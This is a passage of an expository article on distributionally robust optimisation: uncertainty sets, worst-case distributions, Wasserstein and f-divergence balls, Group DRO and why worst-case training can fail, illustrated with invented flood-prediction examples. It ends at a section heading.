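# Worst-case and influential distributions in robust optimisation

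## What is robust optimisation over distributions, and what is in dispute?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for training a predictive model, or making another decision, when the probability distribution of future data is not known exactly. The modeller chooses a set of possible distributions, finds each candidate's worst result across the set, and picks the candidate whose worst result is least bad. Operations researchers have used the idea since the 1950s, at first for questions such as how much stock a newspaper seller should order. Machine-learning researchers took it up because models often perform worse in use than on their training data.

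*Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Qiao and Peng, 2023) illustrates the problem with a flood predictor that is trained on all 89 major floods in the United States from 2000 to 2020 and then predicts poorly for Hurricane Ida in 2021. The paper gives no measurements for this example. Rainfall, terrain and other causes vary from flood to flood, so Qiao and Peng treat each flood as its own distribution. A new flood is then a new distribution, and the old floods are the only evidence about it.

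### From average loss to worst-case loss

A loss is a number that scores a prediction against what happened, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is the average loss over the data a distribution would produce, so with the 0-or-1 loss it is the error rate.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of model $\theta$ on an example with input $x$ (rainfall, terrain) and label $y$ (flood or no flood). With $N$ training examples, ERM solves

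$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses, from the available models, the one with the smallest average loss on the training examples. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this can work well when the source distribution, which produced the training data, is the same as the target distribution, on which people use or test the model. When the two differ, ERM may fail badly.

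Any such difference is a distribution shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) follows a common division of shifts into two types. In an X-shift the inputs change, as when storms bring more rain than they used to. In a Y|X-shift (read "Y given X") the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when the same amount of rain now floods a town because builders have paved the fields that absorbed it.

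Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It was trained on West Virginia records and is 70% accurate there, but only 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop may come from an X-shift, in which Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already predicted poorly, or of kinds that were rare in its training data. It may also come from a Y|X-shift, in which people with the same recorded demographics have different chances of work in the two states. Reweighting the West Virginia records to resemble Maryland's population can help with an X-shift but doesn't correct a Y|X-shift, for which the modeller may need new labels from Maryland or extra input variables. To tell the two shifts apart, Cai and colleagues compare the model's losses in the two states on the kinds of people found in both, because losses can't be compared where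 one state has no data.

No training method can prepare for every shift. As Yu and colleagues point out, a model cannot generalise to a target that bears no resemblance to the source, so some assumption about the type and size of the shift has to come in. In DRO that assumption takes the form of an uncertainty set (many authors write "ambiguity set"), which is the collection of distributions against which the method protects. Call it $\mathcal{U}$. DRO then solves

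$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Robust optimisation over distributions chooses the model whose highest expected loss, over all distributions $Q$ in the set, is lowest. The $Q$ that gives a model its highest expected loss is that model's worst-case distribution, and different models may have different ones.

An invented example makes the contrast with ERM concrete. Suppose past flood data fall into three groups, and a modeller has three candidate models with these error rates:

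| | Heavy rain (70% of data) | Storm surge (20%) | Dam failure (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 50% | 16.0% | 50% |
| Model B | 22% | 16% | 30% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Model C | 14% | 12% | 45% | 16.7% | 45% |

ERM picks model A, which has the lowest average. DRO, with all mixtures of the three groups as its uncertainty set, picks model B.

DRO gives the modeller an upper bound on expected loss. If the target distribution is in the uncertainty set, the chosen model's expected loss there cannot exceed the worst-case value, and no other model has a smaller worst-case loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) state this for one family of uncertainty sets in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, but the logic is general. They also state that the formula does not guarantee that DRO does better than ERM on a shift that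 is not the worst case. For example, model B's error rate is at most 30% on any mixture, but on heavy rain it is more than twice model A's.

### Wald's rule and its descendants

The worst-case rule is older than machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald outlined it in 1939, linked it to game theory in 1945 and gave it its general form in 1950. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) imagined an experimenter who chooses a procedure while Nature chooses the true distribution. A minimax solution is a procedure that minimises the maximum risk over all the distributions Nature might have chosen, where risk is expected loss plus the cost of experimenting. A biography of Wald hosted by the University of St Andrews mentions some disagreement over how much this principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

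Wald wrote that one can hardly say Nature wishes to maximise the risk, but that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to behave as if it did. He recommended this worst-case rule for cases where the experimenter has no usable probabilities for the candidate distributions. An experimenter who does have them can minimise the average risk instead. Wald also showed that, under weak conditions, the minimax procedure is the one that minimises average risk for a particular set of probabilities, the least favourable ones. Following the worst-case rule therefore means acting on a very pessimistic forecast, and any real information about which distributions are likely is a reason to revise it.

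*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO proper to Herbert Scarf. In 1958 Scarf asked how much stock a seller should order when they know only the mean and variance of demand, and took the worst case over every distribution with that mean and variance. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such a set always includes some implausible ones that a seller with plenty of past data could safely rule out. This led researchers to build sets of adjustable size around the observed data instead.

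### Three common uncertainty sets

An f-divergence ball contains reweightings of the training distribution. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $r_i$ of zero or more, and the weights average one. ERM is the case in which every weight equals one. A convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ measures how far the weights stray from that, and the ball of radius $\rho$ admits all weights for which

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(r_i) \le \rho.$$

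The average penalty for departing from equal weights may not exceed the radius. Take $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$, a standard choice known as the chi-squared divergence, and four past floods. The weights 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 have an average penalty of 0.1875, so a ball of radius 0.2 contains this reweighting and a ball of radius 0.1 does not. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) describes the training as a game in which an imaginary adversary sets the weights to raise the loss, and the learner then minimises the reweighted loss. The adversary can make an old flood count double but cannot add a flood that is missing from the data.

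A Wasserstein ball lifts that restriction. It contains every distribution that can be made from the training distribution by moving probability mass, up to a stated average distance. This average is the share of mass moved times how far it moves. If floods differ only in rainfall, adding 10 mm to every past flood gives an average distance of 10 mm, and so does adding 100 mm to a tenth of them. The ball can therefore include distributions with floods heavier than any on record, which is attractive for a case like Ida. But someone has to define the distance between two data points, which is harder for satellite images than for millimetres of rain. Duchi and Namkoong add that the resulting problems remain difficult to compute except in restricted cases.

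Group DRO starts from groups that someone has already named, such as individual floods, hospitals or US states. Its uncertainty set consists of all their mixtures,

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{e} q_e P_e \;:\; q_e \ge 0,\; \sum_e q_e = 1 \Big\},$$

where $P_e$ is the distribution of group $e$ and $q_e$ its share of the mixture. In words: blend the groups in any proportions at all. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so no blend is worse than the single group with the highest loss, and this is why the table above needed only a "worst group" column. Group DRO in this form has no radius to set. Its protection depends entirely on how somebody drew the groups.

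### What the radius controls

For the two kinds of ball, the radius sets how large a shift the model must withstand. At radius zero, the ball contains only the training distribution and DRO reduces to ERM. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes the opposite extreme, where the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. DRO then becomes classical robust optimisation, which optimises for the single worst outcome without using probabilities.

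Between these extremes there is a trade-off, and Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, have put it into a formula. For a Wasserstein ball $\mathcal{B}(P_S, r)$ of radius $r$ around the source distribution $P_S$, they prove that the excess loss on the target $P_T$ is at most

$$L \cdot \min_{P \in \mathcal{B}(P_S,\,r)} d_W(P, P_T) \;+\; C_2(r) \;+\; C_n.$$

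The first term is the Wasserstein distance from the target to the nearest member of the ball, times a constant $L$ that limits how fast the loss can change as the data move. The second is a penalty for robustness, which grows with the radius. The third does not depend on the radius. ERM has a similar bound, with the full distance from source to target in the first term and no penalty. So a larger ball helps as long as its edge gets closer to the target. Once the target is inside, the distance is zero, and further growth only increases the penalty. Because both bounds are upper limits on the error, they do not determine the best radius, and the modeller still needs some idea of how large the shift will be.

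Li and colleagues also distinguish the loss on the actual target from the worst-case loss over the set. Earlier theory mostly bounded either the worst-case loss or the loss with no shift. These bounds only get worse as the ball grows, so they don't show the benefit of making the ball large enough to include the target. In much of this theory, the radius also shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. A shrinking ball protects against sampling error, but, as Duchi and Namkoong explain, the radius has to stay fixed to protect against a real shift in the distribution.

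### The dispute

Qiao and Peng make two criticisms of DRO. The first is that the set can contain implausible distributions. A ball has to be large to cover a wide range of shifts, and a large ball is likely to include implausible distributions, for instance ones dominated by outliers. Training against these, they argue, yields overly pessimistic models whose predictions carry little confidence. Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning*, had already found that a learner who guards against too broad a set cannot predict anything with confidence, and they used unlabelled data to remove "unrealistic" members. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, address the same problem by using a generative model, which produces synthetic data, to build sets whose members are consistent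 with the reference distribution but diverse enough to cover many scenarios.

The other complaint is about which distributions training concentrates on. Qiao and Peng argue that the worst-case groups need not be the influential ones, which they define as those "truly connected to unseen distributions". Using a smaller set of distributions does not solve this problem. Group DRO already considers only mixtures of observed groups, and it still gives the most weight to whichever group has the highest loss. High loss alone is weak evidence that the next flood will resemble that group. Floods from dam failures, for example, might be hard to predict because they are unlike other floods. The argument depends heavily on what "connected" means. Qiao and Peng give it a working definition using a graph of the groups, but other definitions are possible.

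A defender of DRO can reply that the method never depended on the worst case occurring. Wald made the same point about Nature, and the upper bound on loss holds for every distribution in the set. Assessing this reply involves three separate questions: whether the worst case will occur, whether training on it helps on the distribution that does occur, and whether something else would help more.

If the next flood in the invented table is a hurricane on which every model performs as it did on past storm surges, model B, the choice of DRO, errs on 16% of the new data, and model A, the choice of ERM, errs on 20%. Training against the worst case, dam failure, therefore helped even though no dam failed. A modeller who knew that storm surge was the relevant group would have chosen model C, which errs on only 12%, although it has neither the lowest average loss nor the lowest worst-case loss. But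 model B's error on storm surge could easily have been 26%. DRO would still have selected it, and training against dam failure would have done harm. The DRO objective does not determine which of these outcomes occurs, so the question must be settled partly by experiment.

Qiao and Peng write that optimising over worst-case "rather than" influential distributions compromises out-of-distribution resilience, meaning how well a model keeps its performance on distributions absent from its training data. Their claim is that optimising over influential distributions would help more than distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does. This could be true even if DRO beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on every new distribution, so experiments that compare DRO only with ERM cannot refute it. Showing that deployed models rarely meet their worst case does not refute DRO's defenders either.

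## What do the worst-case distributions look like?

For a fixed model, finding the worst-case distribution is a separate problem, and often an easy one. Each training example $i$ has a loss $\ell_i$. If the adversary can only use these examples, it chooses the share $q_i$ of the future data that each one gets, so as to make $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ as large as possible. Rahimian and Mehrotra point out that with finitely many examples, the uncertainty set is a set of such lists of shares. Because the sum is linear in the shares, the losses determine the direction in which it increases fastest, and the shape of the set determines which shares maximise it. The solution is all-or-nothing if the set has sharp corners, whereas a rounded edge gives a graded solution in which examples with higher losses get larger shares.

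Five invented records illustrate the differences. All five are storms that caused no flood, with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 mm of rain. The current model's losses on them are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0, with a mean of 1.0. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, a common choice for classifiers, then the model gave "no flood" a probability of 90% for the 10 mm storm, 67% for the 40 mm one and less than 2% for the 60 mm one.

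### Reweighting the records

The simplest adversary faces only a cap on the weight of each example. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. It equals the highest average loss over all reweightings in which no example counts more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. The adversary gives the example with the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then moves to the next highest, and stops when the weights add up to one.

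With $\alpha = 20\%$ the cap is five times the original weight, so the 60 mm storm can receive all the weight and the worst-case loss is 4.0. With $\alpha = 40\%$ no storm can receive more than half the weight, and the worst-case loss is $(4.0 + 0.4)/2 = 2.2$. Such a distribution describes a subgroup making up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. The modeller doesn't have to know which storms belong to the subgroup, because the losses determine this.

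The Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball is the f-divergence ball with $f(t) = t \log t$. To find its worst case, replace the limit on the size of the shift by a price $\tau$ on it, and maximise

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;-\; \tau \sum_i q_i \log (N q_i).$$

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another can bring no gain, which forces $\log(Nq_i)$ to equal $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant. Hence

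$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

This is exponential tilting, and $\tau$ is called the temperature. At temperature 1, each extra unit of loss multiplies an example's weight by about 2.7. Before scaling, the 60 mm storm has weight $e^{4.0} \approx 54.6$ and the other four total about 5.2, so its share is $54.6/59.8$, or 91%. The expected loss with these weights is 3.68. Lower temperatures correspond to larger balls. Temperature 1 matches a radius of about 1.20 here, while putting all the weight on one storm requires a radius of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$.

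For the chi-squared ball, write each weight as $r_i = 1 + d_i$, where the changes $d_i$ add up to zero. Let the size of the ball be the largest allowed average of $d_i^2$. (With the factor of one half used in the definition above, size 1 is radius 0.5.) The rise in expected loss is the average of $d_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. For a given size, this average is largest when the changes are proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So

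$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{mean} + \sqrt{\text{size}} \times \text{standard deviation},$$

as long as no weight becomes negative. The squared deviations in the example are 0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 9.00. They average 2.26, which makes the standard deviation 1.50 and the worst-case loss at size 1 equal to 2.50. The 60 mm storm gets weight $1 + 3/1.50$, about three times its original weight, or 60% of the data.

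| Share of each storm (its loss) | 10 mm (0.1) | 20 mm (0.2) | 30 mm (0.3) | 40 mm (0.4) | 60 mm (4.0) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.20 |
| KL, temperature 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 91.4% | 3.68 |
| Chi-squared, size 1 | 8.0% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 59.9% | 2.50 |

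The rows are for balls of different sizes, so they are not evidence that KL is harsher than chi-squared. At temperature 2, tilting would put 62% on the last storm, close to the figure in the chi-squared row. The pattern of the weights does differ, however. Duchi and Namkoong show that CVaR and chi-squared belong to one family, in which the worst case counts only losses above a threshold. In the chi-squared row, the threshold is below all five losses, so every storm keeps some weight. When the ball's size exceeds about 2.8, the threshold rises above 0.1, the 10 mm storm gets no weight, and the simple formula overstates the worst-case loss.

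Every row of the table describes the same five storms in new proportions, but reweighting them can still change the relation between inputs and labels. If two storms brought 50 mm of rain and only one caused a flood, a model that predicts a flood for both has a higher loss on the storm that caused none. The adversary raises the weight of that record, so 50 mm of rain leads to a flood less often in the reweighted data. Duchi and Namkoong call their method more conservative than most techniques for adapting a model to a known target, because it guards against joint changes in inputs and labels, whereas those techniques assume an X-shift.

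### Moving the records

A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary alter the records themselves, so the worst case depends not only on the five losses but also on the model's loss at amounts of rain that no record contains. Suppose the loss on a "no flood" record is the rainfall in mm divided by 100 below 50 mm, and 4.0 from 50 mm upwards, where the model confidently predicts a flood. With a radius of 5 mm, the adversary can move the five records by up to 25 mm in total.

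The adversary gains most by moving the storms whose loss rises most per millimetre. Moving the 40 mm storm to 50 mm raises its loss by 3.6 and uses 10 mm of the budget. Moving the 30 mm storm to 50 mm raises its loss by 3.7 but uses 20 mm, and moving either of the two lightest storms would use even more. The adversary therefore moves the 40 mm storm first and uses the remaining 15 mm on the 30 mm storm. This is enough to move three quarters of that storm's mass to 50 mm, while the last quarter stays at 30 mm. Now 55% of the data have a loss of 4.0, and the expected loss has risen from 1.0 to 2.275.

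Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, proved that this pattern is general. Let $c(z, z_i)$ be the cost of moving record $z_i$ to $z$, and let $\lambda$ be the price per unit of cost at which the adversary just uses up its budget. Each record then goes to a point

$$z_i^* \in \arg\max_{z}\; \big\{\, \ell(\theta; z) - \lambda\, c(z, z_i) \,\big\},$$

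the place where loss minus the price of getting there is highest. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.185 per millimetre, the price at which moving the 30 mm storm and leaving it alone are equally good.

A worst case of this kind needs at most $N+1$ points for $N$ records. Choosing what fraction of each record to move is a linear programme with a single budget, which always has a best solution that splits at most one record. Kuhn and colleagues describe how the proven bound fell from $N+3$ in 2012 to $N+2$ and then $N+1$. Only $N$ points are needed when the loss is concave in the data and the data are bounded. In general, splitting a record can greatly increase the expected loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives an example with one data point at 0 and a radius of 1. Moving half of the point's mass to position 2 gives an expected loss of 0.5, while moving the whole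 point as far as the budget allows gives no loss.

A worst-case distribution does not always exist. Gao and Kleywegt consider a data point at 0 and a loss that is zero up to some distance and then rises steadily. The adversary can move 1% of the mass 100 radii away, or 0.1% of it 1,000 radii away. Moving less mass farther away always raises the expected loss slightly, but never to its limit. In a flood model, this would mean ever larger and rarer storms. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) also gives an example with no worst-case distribution, and proves that under certain conditions one exists and consists of separate points near the data.

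Gao and Kleywegt argue that Wasserstein worst cases usually look more reasonable than those from f-divergences. They tested this on the newsvendor problem, with demand between 0 and 100 copies and equal costs for ordering one copy too many or too few. They drew 50 or 500 observations and sized each ball to contain the true distribution with a probability above 95%. When the true demand was centred on 50, the Wasserstein worst case had two smooth humps, one at low demand and one at high demand. The f-divergence worst case had a large spike at exactly 100, the highest demand allowed.

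That rival used Burg entropy, $f(t) = -\log t$. An f-divergence adversary can usually only reweight old records, but with Burg entropy it can also put weight on one unobserved outcome, the one with the highest loss, however extreme. The KL and chi-squared balls in the table don't allow this, so the comparison isn't evidence against them. Their weakness is that they exclude every new storm, including plausible ones.

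### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Moving a record towards higher loss, with a penalty per unit of distance, produces such inputs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, based a training method on this connection. They fix the penalty in advance and let the radius follow from it. Each record can then be altered independently of the others, and the worst-case distribution is the training set with each record replaced by its altered version.

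Each training step picks a record, alters it in the direction that raises the loss minus the penalty for the change, and updates the model on the altered record. In the experiments, each alteration took 15 small steps, and training took five to ten times as long as ERM. This procedure reliably finds the worst point only if the loss is smooth and the penalty is high, which limits it to small shifts. For large shifts, the method is a heuristic. For networks built from ReLU units, a common component with a kink in its response, finding the exact worst alteration is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

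Ordinary adversarial training lets every record move by up to the same maximum distance, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance. If each of the five storms may move by up to 5 mm, none of the first four reaches 50 mm, and the expected loss rises only from 1.0 to 1.04. The Wasserstein adversary with the same average distance raised the expected loss to 2.275, because it could use the whole budget on the 40 mm and 30 mm storms, the two closest below the 50 mm mark.

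The altered records keep their old labels in both versions because Sinha and colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label. This is sensible for an imperceptible change to a photograph, but less so for a change to a storm. The adversary turns a 40 mm storm without a flood into a 50 mm storm without a flood, although the extra 10 mm might well have flooded the town.

### Smoothing the worst case

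A worst case made of a few isolated points is an odd forecast for a quantity such as rainfall, which can take any value. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, ask whether a method that prepares for such distributions is guarding against the wrong ones. Their remedy is the Sinkhorn distance, which adds to the transport cost a penalty on concentrated movements. The strength of the penalty is $\varepsilon$. Each record $z_i$ now spreads into a cloud, whose density at $z$ is proportional to

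$$\exp\!\left( \frac{\ell(\theta; z) - \lambda\, c(z, z_i)}{\lambda\, \varepsilon} \right).$$

The Wasserstein adversary maximises the quantity in the numerator. The Sinkhorn adversary uses the same quantity for exponential tilting, so the cloud is densest where the Wasserstein adversary would have put its points and thins out around them. With the same transport penalty as before, the 30 mm storm would become a cloud with peaks at 30 mm and 50 mm and some mass at 55 or 60 mm. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the clouds contract and the problem becomes the Wasserstein one.

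Smoothness also makes the worst case easier to sample. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start at a training record and repeatedly step towards higher values of loss minus cost, adding random noise each time. This samples from the Sinkhorn worst case, and removing the noise gives the procedure of Sinha and colleagues. Xu and Zhu found that badly chosen settings produce unrealistic samples, and they suggest using samples from earlier steps when this happens. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, computes the worst-case distribution together with the robust decision and proposes using that distribution as a source of scenarios for stress tests. A smooth worst-case distribution can still be very unlikely, because smoothing fills the gaps between the points but the distribution still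 favours high losses.

### All the weight on one group

In Group DRO, the worst-case blend of groups is the single group with the highest loss, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. For example, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trains models on Waterbirds, a data set of photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. When that group has the highest loss, the worst-case distribution contains only those images, and each counts about 86 times as much as in ordinary training.

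Sagawa and colleagues found training unstable in some settings when they used an earlier method that jumps to the worst group at every step. Their own method changes the weights gradually. If $L_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, the new weight is

$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. In practice the method estimates the losses from a few examples at a time. After each change of the weights, it updates the model, with each example's pull on the model multiplied by the weight of its group.

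This applies exponential tilting in small steps. If each of the five storms is a group and $\eta$ is 0.1, one step raises the share of the 60 mm storm from 20% to 27%. Ten steps at constant losses raise it to 91%, exactly the share at temperature 1. In real training the losses change, because the model learns most from the group with the most weight and its loss there falls. The weights depend on losses added up over the whole run, so a group that was hard early on can keep a high weight for some time after the model has improved on it. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the average of the models produced during training approaches the lowest possible value. They rely on experiments for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

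### What these answers have in common

The worst-case distribution depends on the model. Suppose training on the 60 mm storm cuts its loss from 4.0 to 0.2 but raises the loss on the 10 mm storm from 0.1 to 0.9. CVaR on the worst 20% then moves all its weight from the 60 mm storm to the 10 mm storm. Tilting at temperature 1 lowers the 60 mm storm's share from 91% to 16% and gives the 10 mm storm 32%. A Wasserstein worst case can change more gradually. Sinha and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and a large enough penalty on moving records, the altered records move at most in proportion to the change in the model. But different models can have different worst cases. When Sinha and colleagues altered a handwritten 8 until each of five differently trained models misread it, one model read it as a 2, another as a 0 and the other three as a 3.

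Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the losses and the sets involved are convex, training on the final worst case with suitable fixed weights can match DRO, which agrees with Wald's result about least favourable probabilities. These weights usually blend several groups, because training lowers the highest loss until other groups tie with it. Finding them requires solving the DRO problem first, so using fixed weights doesn't save any work. Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

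Within the set, loss alone determines which distribution is the worst. The 60 mm storm may have a high loss because someone recorded it wrongly, because it fell on the one town with excellent drains, or because new drains now prevent such floods everywhere. It is a good guide to the next storm only in the last case, but the loss is 4.0 in all three, so the resulting weights are the same. Experiments are needed to determine how much damage wrongly recorded examples do. In a Wasserstein ball, distance also matters, but only as a penalty for changing a record.

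These formulas also don't contain the probability that a distribution will occur. A radius can have a statistical meaning. Gao and Kleywegt mention, for example, that an f-divergence ball can serve as a confidence region. Such a region expresses uncertainty about the distribution that produced the past data, but it doesn't give probabilities for future distributions.

Closeness is also a poor substitute for probability if the measure of closeness is wrong for the problem. Gao and Kleywegt show this by comparing the distribution of greys in a photograph that has lost some contrast with those of the true image and of an image far too dark to make out. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so a ball of radius 40 includes the true image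 and excludes the dark one. But that ball treats a distribution at distance 39 the same as one at distance 1, and the worst case is usually at the edge.

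## Why can training against the worst case fail to help?

Between 2018 and 2022 researchers traced poor results with DRO to four problems. When the loss is the error rate, a robust objective can rank classifiers exactly as the ordinary average does. The high losses that DRO emphasises can come from faulty records, or from outcomes that no available model could have predicted. A large neural network can fit every training group so well that no group has a high training loss left to reduce.

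### When both objectives choose the same classifier

Modellers usually train a classifier on a smooth loss but judge it by its error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that taking the worst case over an f-divergence ball adds almost nothing to this judgement. When every loss is 0 or 1, the adversary gains nothing by weighting one mistake more heavily than another, because giving all mistakes their average weight leaves the expected loss unchanged and, since $f$ is convex, never increases the divergence. So the adversary needs only two weights, one for mistakes and one for correct answers, and the best pair depends only on the classifier's error rate $p$.

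The chi-squared ball shows this in numbers. Losses of 0 and 1 with mean $p$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the formula of mean plus scaled standard deviation becomes

$$\text{worst-case error} = p + \sqrt{\text{size}}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

In a ball of size 0.25, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 5% has a worst-case error of 5% + 0.5 × 21.8%, or 15.9%. The adversary counts each mistake 3.18 times and each correct answer 0.89 times. For an ordinary error rate of 10%, the worst-case error is 25%. The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 100%, at an ordinary error rate of 80%. Below that point, if one classifier has a lower ordinary error rate than another, it also has a lower worst-case error.

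A classifier's worst-case error doesn't depend on where its mistakes are. If the first classifier makes all its mistakes on storm surges and the second spreads them evenly, their worst-case errors are still 15.9% and 25%. Each classifier has its own adversary, which only makes that classifier's mistakes more common.

The theorem covers all f-divergence balls, and it holds on a training sample as well as on the full distribution. The one exception is a tie, where classifiers with different error rates have the same worst-case error. In a chi-squared ball of size 9, for example, every classifier with an error rate of 10% or more has a worst-case error of 100%, so the robust objective is the same at 10% as at 40%. Even then, the classifier that ERM chooses is one of the robust optima.

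Error rates change in jumps, which makes them hard to train on, so Hu and colleagues also studied the smooth losses that modellers use instead. Their second theorem makes the strong assumptions that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and may choose any function. With a standard classification loss and a differentiable $f$, the robust classifier then predicts the label that is most common for each input in the training distribution, at almost every input to which the worst case gives weight. If it predicted the rarer label at some input, the adversary would have had to put extra weight on that label, which the classifier gets right. Moving some of that weight to the other label would raise the loss and also bring the adversary's distribution closer to the training distribution.

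The third theorem applies to finite data and to realistic models, including neural networks, as long as the output is a single number. Any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM can settle with a steeper loss, meaning one whose slope grows faster as the loss gets larger. For example, take a KL ball and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and larger when it is more confident in the right answer. Exponential tilting at temperature 1 multiplies the slope of this loss by $1+e^{-m}$, which gives the slope of the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$. For an example that the classifier gets confidently wrong, with a margin of −5, the slope of the exponential loss is 148 times as large as for a borderline example, compared with about twice as large under the logistic loss.

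For classification, DRO therefore replaces one loss aimed at the training distribution with another that is more sensitive to outliers. The two losses can still lead to different classifiers when the model is limited, so "changes nothing" is strictly true only of the ranking by error rate. Regression is an exception, because the modeller often cares about the same squared loss in training and in use. A steeper loss can then give protection, although a few outliers can ruin it. The same is true for anyone who uses a classifier's probabilities and cares about the smooth loss itself. When Hu and colleagues scored their classifiers on that loss, DRO had the lowest worst-case loss.

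Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, build on the ranking result and show that robustness can still change how much data a modeller needs. In the ball of size 0.25, a worst-case error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.037%. If some available classifier makes no mistakes, the data needed grow like $1/\varepsilon$ for an ordinary error of $\varepsilon$, and like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ in a chi-squared ball of fixed size. ERM achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors, so a robust target can justify collecting more data even where it doesn't justify changing the training method.

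Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They propose grouping the data by class, subtype, time or place, and allowing only one weight per group. This is Group DRO with a limit on how far the mixture of groups can move. For a chi-squared limit that is not too large, the worst-case error is again the average plus a scaled standard deviation, but the standard deviation is now that of the group errors.

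With the grouped method, it matters where the mistakes are. For example, with two groups of equal size, one classifier might err on 10% of each group, and another on 0% of one and 18% of the other. ERM prefers the second classifier because its average error is 9%. With an uncertainty set of size 0.25, the second classifier's worst-case error is 13.5% and the first's is 10%, so the grouped method picks the first.

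The experiments used linear models, KL balls and 50 random splits of each data set. In the results below, the adversary changes the class frequencies.

| Test error | Average: ERM | Average: DRO | Average: grouped DRO | Worst case over classes: ERM | Worst case: DRO | Worst case: grouped DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
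| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Ungrouped DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight data sets, though the gap on Adult was tiny. The first theorem implies that its worst-case error rate was also higher, even within the ball it had trained for. The grouped method had a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight, and on all four data sets where the frequencies of subclasses changed. However, it could raise the average error sharply. In the subclass test on Letter, the worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0% while the average error rose from 17.5% to 34.2%. The tests applied exactly the kind of shift the method had trained for, so they provide no evidence about shifts that don't follow the group boundaries.

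### When the highest losses are faulty records

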